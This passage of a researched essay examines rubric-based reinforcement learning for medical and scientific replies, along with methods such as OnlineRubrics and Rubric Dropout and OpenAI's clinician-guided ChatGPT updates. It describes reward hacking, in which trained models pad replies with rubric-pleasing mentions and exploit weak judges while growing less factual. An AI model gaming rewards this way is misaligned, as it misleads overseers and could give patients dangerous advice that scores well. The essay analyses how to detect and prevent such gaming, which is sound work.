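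The gain may have little to do with expertise. Bansal and colleagues did not train on a machine-written rubric for comparison, and a language model could easily have proposed the same four criteria. Despite the title, their test also used general-knowledge questions with known answers. The study therefore shows that a short rubric can improve an automatic reward, and that 100 graded examples are enough to write one.

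Other work on machine-written rubrics still uses experts as the standard. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models writing HealthBench rubrics without examples captured some of the general intent but missed fine clinical detail. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) refined model-written rubrics by checking which criteria separated sample replies. Training on the refined rubrics gave a HealthBench score 4.5% better than training on rubrics from the strongest rival automatic method, but this result does not show how either set of rubrics compares with a physician's.

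On balance, expert knowledge seems to help somewhat, but experts may not need to provide it as criteria. But most of the comparisons measure success by a model's score on a rubric, and training can raise that score while making the replies worse.

### Why training finds gaps that grading misses

When a pharmacist grades replies from a model that hasn't been trained on the grading criteria, a mention of black stools as a warning sign is good evidence that the reply gives proper weight to the risk of bleeding, because the model had no other particular reason to include it. Once training rewards the mention, the model can learn to add it to any reply, whether or not the rest of the advice is sound.

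Training can also reinforce faults that an expert is likely to miss. Suppose a fault occurs in 1% of replies and raises the score. An expert who reads 30 random replies probably won't see it. But if the model writes 16 replies to each of 20,000 questions, it produces the fault about 3,200 times in a single pass, and each pass can make the fault more common.

The ibuprofen rubric has such a gap. A reply could meet all three positive criteria and then suggest skipping warfarin on the days the patient takes ibuprofen, which could lead to a dangerous clot. The reply would still score 1.00, because the rubric only penalizes calling the combination safe. An expert grading a few dozen replies might never see this advice, in which case the omission would do no harm. But in training, the reward would not discourage the model from giving it.

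Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. This can happen without any intent on the model's part if bad replies sometimes score better than good ones.

### When scores and quality part company

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two causes of reward hacking. The judge can misapply the rubric, or the rubric can omit something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on machine-generated medical and scientific rubrics, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then checked the results.

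With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the score from the three checkers levelled off. Early in training, all three checkers rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the weak judge counted as newly satisfied, and this share later rose to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

In about a third of the mistakes, a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit when the reply did only one. In others, the judge credited a claim that the reply only implied, or accepted any text on the right topic. The usual rule that a criterion should test exactly one thing would probably prevent many of these errors. The rule matters more in training than in grading because the model learns which half of a double criterion is easier to meet.

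Training with a better judge still produced replies that the checkers liked less overall. After medical training with the strong judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but they preferred the original model's reply on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed on average as follows:

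| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that most of the criteria rewarded replies for mentioning something. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that check whether a reply contains a fact, disclaimer or format carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise faults or require the judge to verify a claim carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, in the second. Replies became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

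This evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics fixed the problem, and they trained only one model per setting. The checkers were also language models, which may penalize long replies more than patients would. Still, the fall in factual correctness is hard to explain as a matter of taste.

Physician-written rubrics also put more weight on including things than on avoiding faults or being correct, though the imbalance is smaller. In HealthBench, the split is 76.1% to 22.5%. The model's HealthBench score rose throughout training with the strong judge, but the checkers, judging without the rubric, preferred the original model's replies. A higher HealthBench score after training is therefore weak evidence of better medical advice, including in the comparisons of expert-written and machine-written rubrics.

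*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a similar problem in scientific writing. The first rubrics a model wrote were long lists of content that each section should cover. Machine-written text scored higher on them than text by human experts, who had deliberately left some of that content out. The experts' text began to score higher only after several rounds of revising the instructions for writing the rubrics.

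### Asking experts about bad answers that look good

If a team asks experts what a good reply should contain, they tend to list items, and most of the resulting criteria reward replies for including them. A team that plans to train on the rubric should also ask what a bad reply would contain if it looked good enough to fool a patient or a busy colleague.

Cognitive task analysis suits this purpose because its interviewers ask where a novice would go wrong. The interviewer could show the pharmacist the four criteria and ask how a careless student might earn full marks while giving dangerous advice. She might describe a student who tells the patient to skip her warfarin. A 10-point penalty for that advice would lower the reply's score from 1.00 to 6/16, or 0.38.

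The usual Delphi questionnaire is less suitable, because a panel that rates the importance of things to include will rarely think of faults. The obstetricians who listed 66 steps of a caesarean section, for example, were asked what to do. A simple remedy is to ask for two lists in the open round, one of things a good answer needs and one of things that would make a polished answer unacceptable. The panel should then deduct enough points for the faults to outweigh what a reply can gain from them.

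Better still, the team can train briefly, collect the highest-scoring replies and ask experts to find what is wrong with them. This shows the pharmacist the faults that training produces, which she might never have imagined. As with any criterion drawn from outputs, she should check each new penalty against other replies.

Models seem to be poor at foreseeing such faults. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their machine-written rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that these criteria were too vague to help, because anticipating a model's worst mistakes takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. If so, it would be more useful for experts to write penalties than to list what an answer should contain. This could be tested directly by training one model on a machine-written rubric and another on the same rubric with penalties written by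 physicians. Clinicians would then compare the models' replies without seeing either rubric.

### Adding criteria during training

No expert can foresee every fault, so Rezaei and colleagues add criteria while the model trains. In their method, OnlineRubrics, a second model compares a reply from the model in training with one from an earlier version of that model, and turns important differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. Each question gains about eight criteria after eight comparisons, once duplicates are removed, and these count towards the reward at that step.

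In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the original rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two replies mention this, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. The rubric gives both replies full marks, but comparing them can suggest a criterion that separates them.

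Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If a reply's true value is a weighted sum of everything that matters, the error in each training step is at most a fixed multiple of the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding missing criteria with the right weights lowers this limit, but adding wrong ones doesn't, and a team can't use the proof to tell the two kinds apart.

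The method improved on human-written rubrics alone. On AlpacaEval, the win rate rose from 46.4% to as much as 55.0%, and the length-corrected win rate rose from 28.0% to as much as 31.5%. Some of the benefit came from having more criteria. On the scientific problems, the original human rubrics led to a score of 39.2, criteria drawn from single replies raised it to 40.9, and criteria drawn from pairs raised it to 41.5.

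The drawback is that a model decides which differences matter, instead of an expert. If the model mistakes confident wording for good advice, the new criteria will reward confidence. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that updating the rubric and the model together with no person involved risks feedback loops and criteria drift. A pharmacist could not review eight new criteria for every question, but she could review a sample, plus every criterion that adds a penalty or changes the advice about danger.

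### Hiding criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left the criteria unchanged but hid a random 30% or 50% of them from each reward calculation. They had observed that a model can repeatedly exploit a fixed criterion, for example by opening every reply with a tidy bulleted summary to satisfy "well-organized". They hid the same criteria for every reply in a group so that the rewards remained comparable.

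GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, scored the model on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. These are Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, the largest one trained. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria hidden | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
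| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. In both subjects, a team that trained without dropout and stopped at the peak would have had a better model than one that used dropout and kept training past the peak. Dropout is most useful when a team can't tell where the peak is, because the training judge's score keeps rising after it.

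Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to find the peak in the checkers' scores that takes little compute. They have the model write replies with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same replies without seeing it. When this likelihood stops rising, the model has probably stopped learning from the rubric. In their tests, this happened within 100 training steps of the peak.

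Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because the model still earns points from one when the other is hidden. When half the criteria are hidden independently, both criteria in a pair are hidden only about 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues' Block Dropout hides similar criteria together, which improved results further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the replies did worse than no intervention, perhaps because it increased the reward for meeting criteria the model was already exploiting.

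Randomly dropping criteria from an expert rubric is risky. If the penalty for calling ibuprofen safe is dropped, replies A and B both score 0.69, and the reward at that step doesn't favour the safe reply. A team should probably exempt gates and serious safety penalties from dropout. Dropout also can't make up for a fault that nobody listed. For example, no selection of the existing criteria would penalise advice to skip warfarin.

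### OpenAI's work with mental health clinicians

Academic experiments use small models, but companies have applied clinicians' standards to widely used products. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT made with help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. These clinicians wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated the models' replies, and advised on the overall approach.

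OpenAI put its standards into detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies. They describe how to recognise a sensitive conversation and how the model should and should not behave in it. The company used the guides to teach the model and to measure its progress, but did not disclose whether it used them directly as a reward signal. It reported that replies that fell short of these standards became 65% to 80% less common.

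This figure shows that the model follows OpenAI's guides more closely. That means better replies for people in distress only if the guides are right, which a score based on the guides can't show. The clinicians' ratings provide a separate check. The table shows the fall in undesired replies by three measures. The falls in the middle column are calculated from the compliance rates OpenAI published for the hard test cases.

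| Subject | Live conversations, by the guides | Hard test cases, by the guides | Hard test cases, by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians found a smaller improvement in every subject. The comparison is imperfect because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the guide-based figures compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The clinicians also belonged to OpenAI's network. Even so, the 39% to 52% fall in replies they considered undesirable is substantial, and it is better evidence than the larger guide-based figures.

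Clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Agreement of 74% would give a kappa of 0.48 if they approved of half the replies, but only 0.19 if they approved of 80%. The updated model complied with OpenAI's guides in 91% to 97% of the hard test cases, so it follows them more consistently than clinicians agree with one another. The guides, like VERA-MH's rubric, have to settle questions on which clinicians differ.

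OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the same kind of automated scores, which models assigned by checking replies against the company's policies. It also reports that accuracy on a factual quiz fell from 46% to 44%. Nothing links the drop to the mental health training in particular, but it is a reason to test qualities that the new criteria do not cover.

OpenAI has since announced tests that simulate extended conversations, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026). *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that clinicians advised on when the model should take earlier warning signs into account, and that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, again on the company's internal tests.

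Stronger evidence came from outside the company in August 2026, when the research organisation Transluce published a test of 77 versions of AI systems in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users. OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied anonymised information about real use. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes had trouble with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. The results suggest that the improvement is real and greatest in the situations that a guide can describe most easily.

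In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. OpenAI said that most earlier mental health evaluations focused on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. Because the benchmark is open, clinicians who weren't involved can examine the criteria and object to them.
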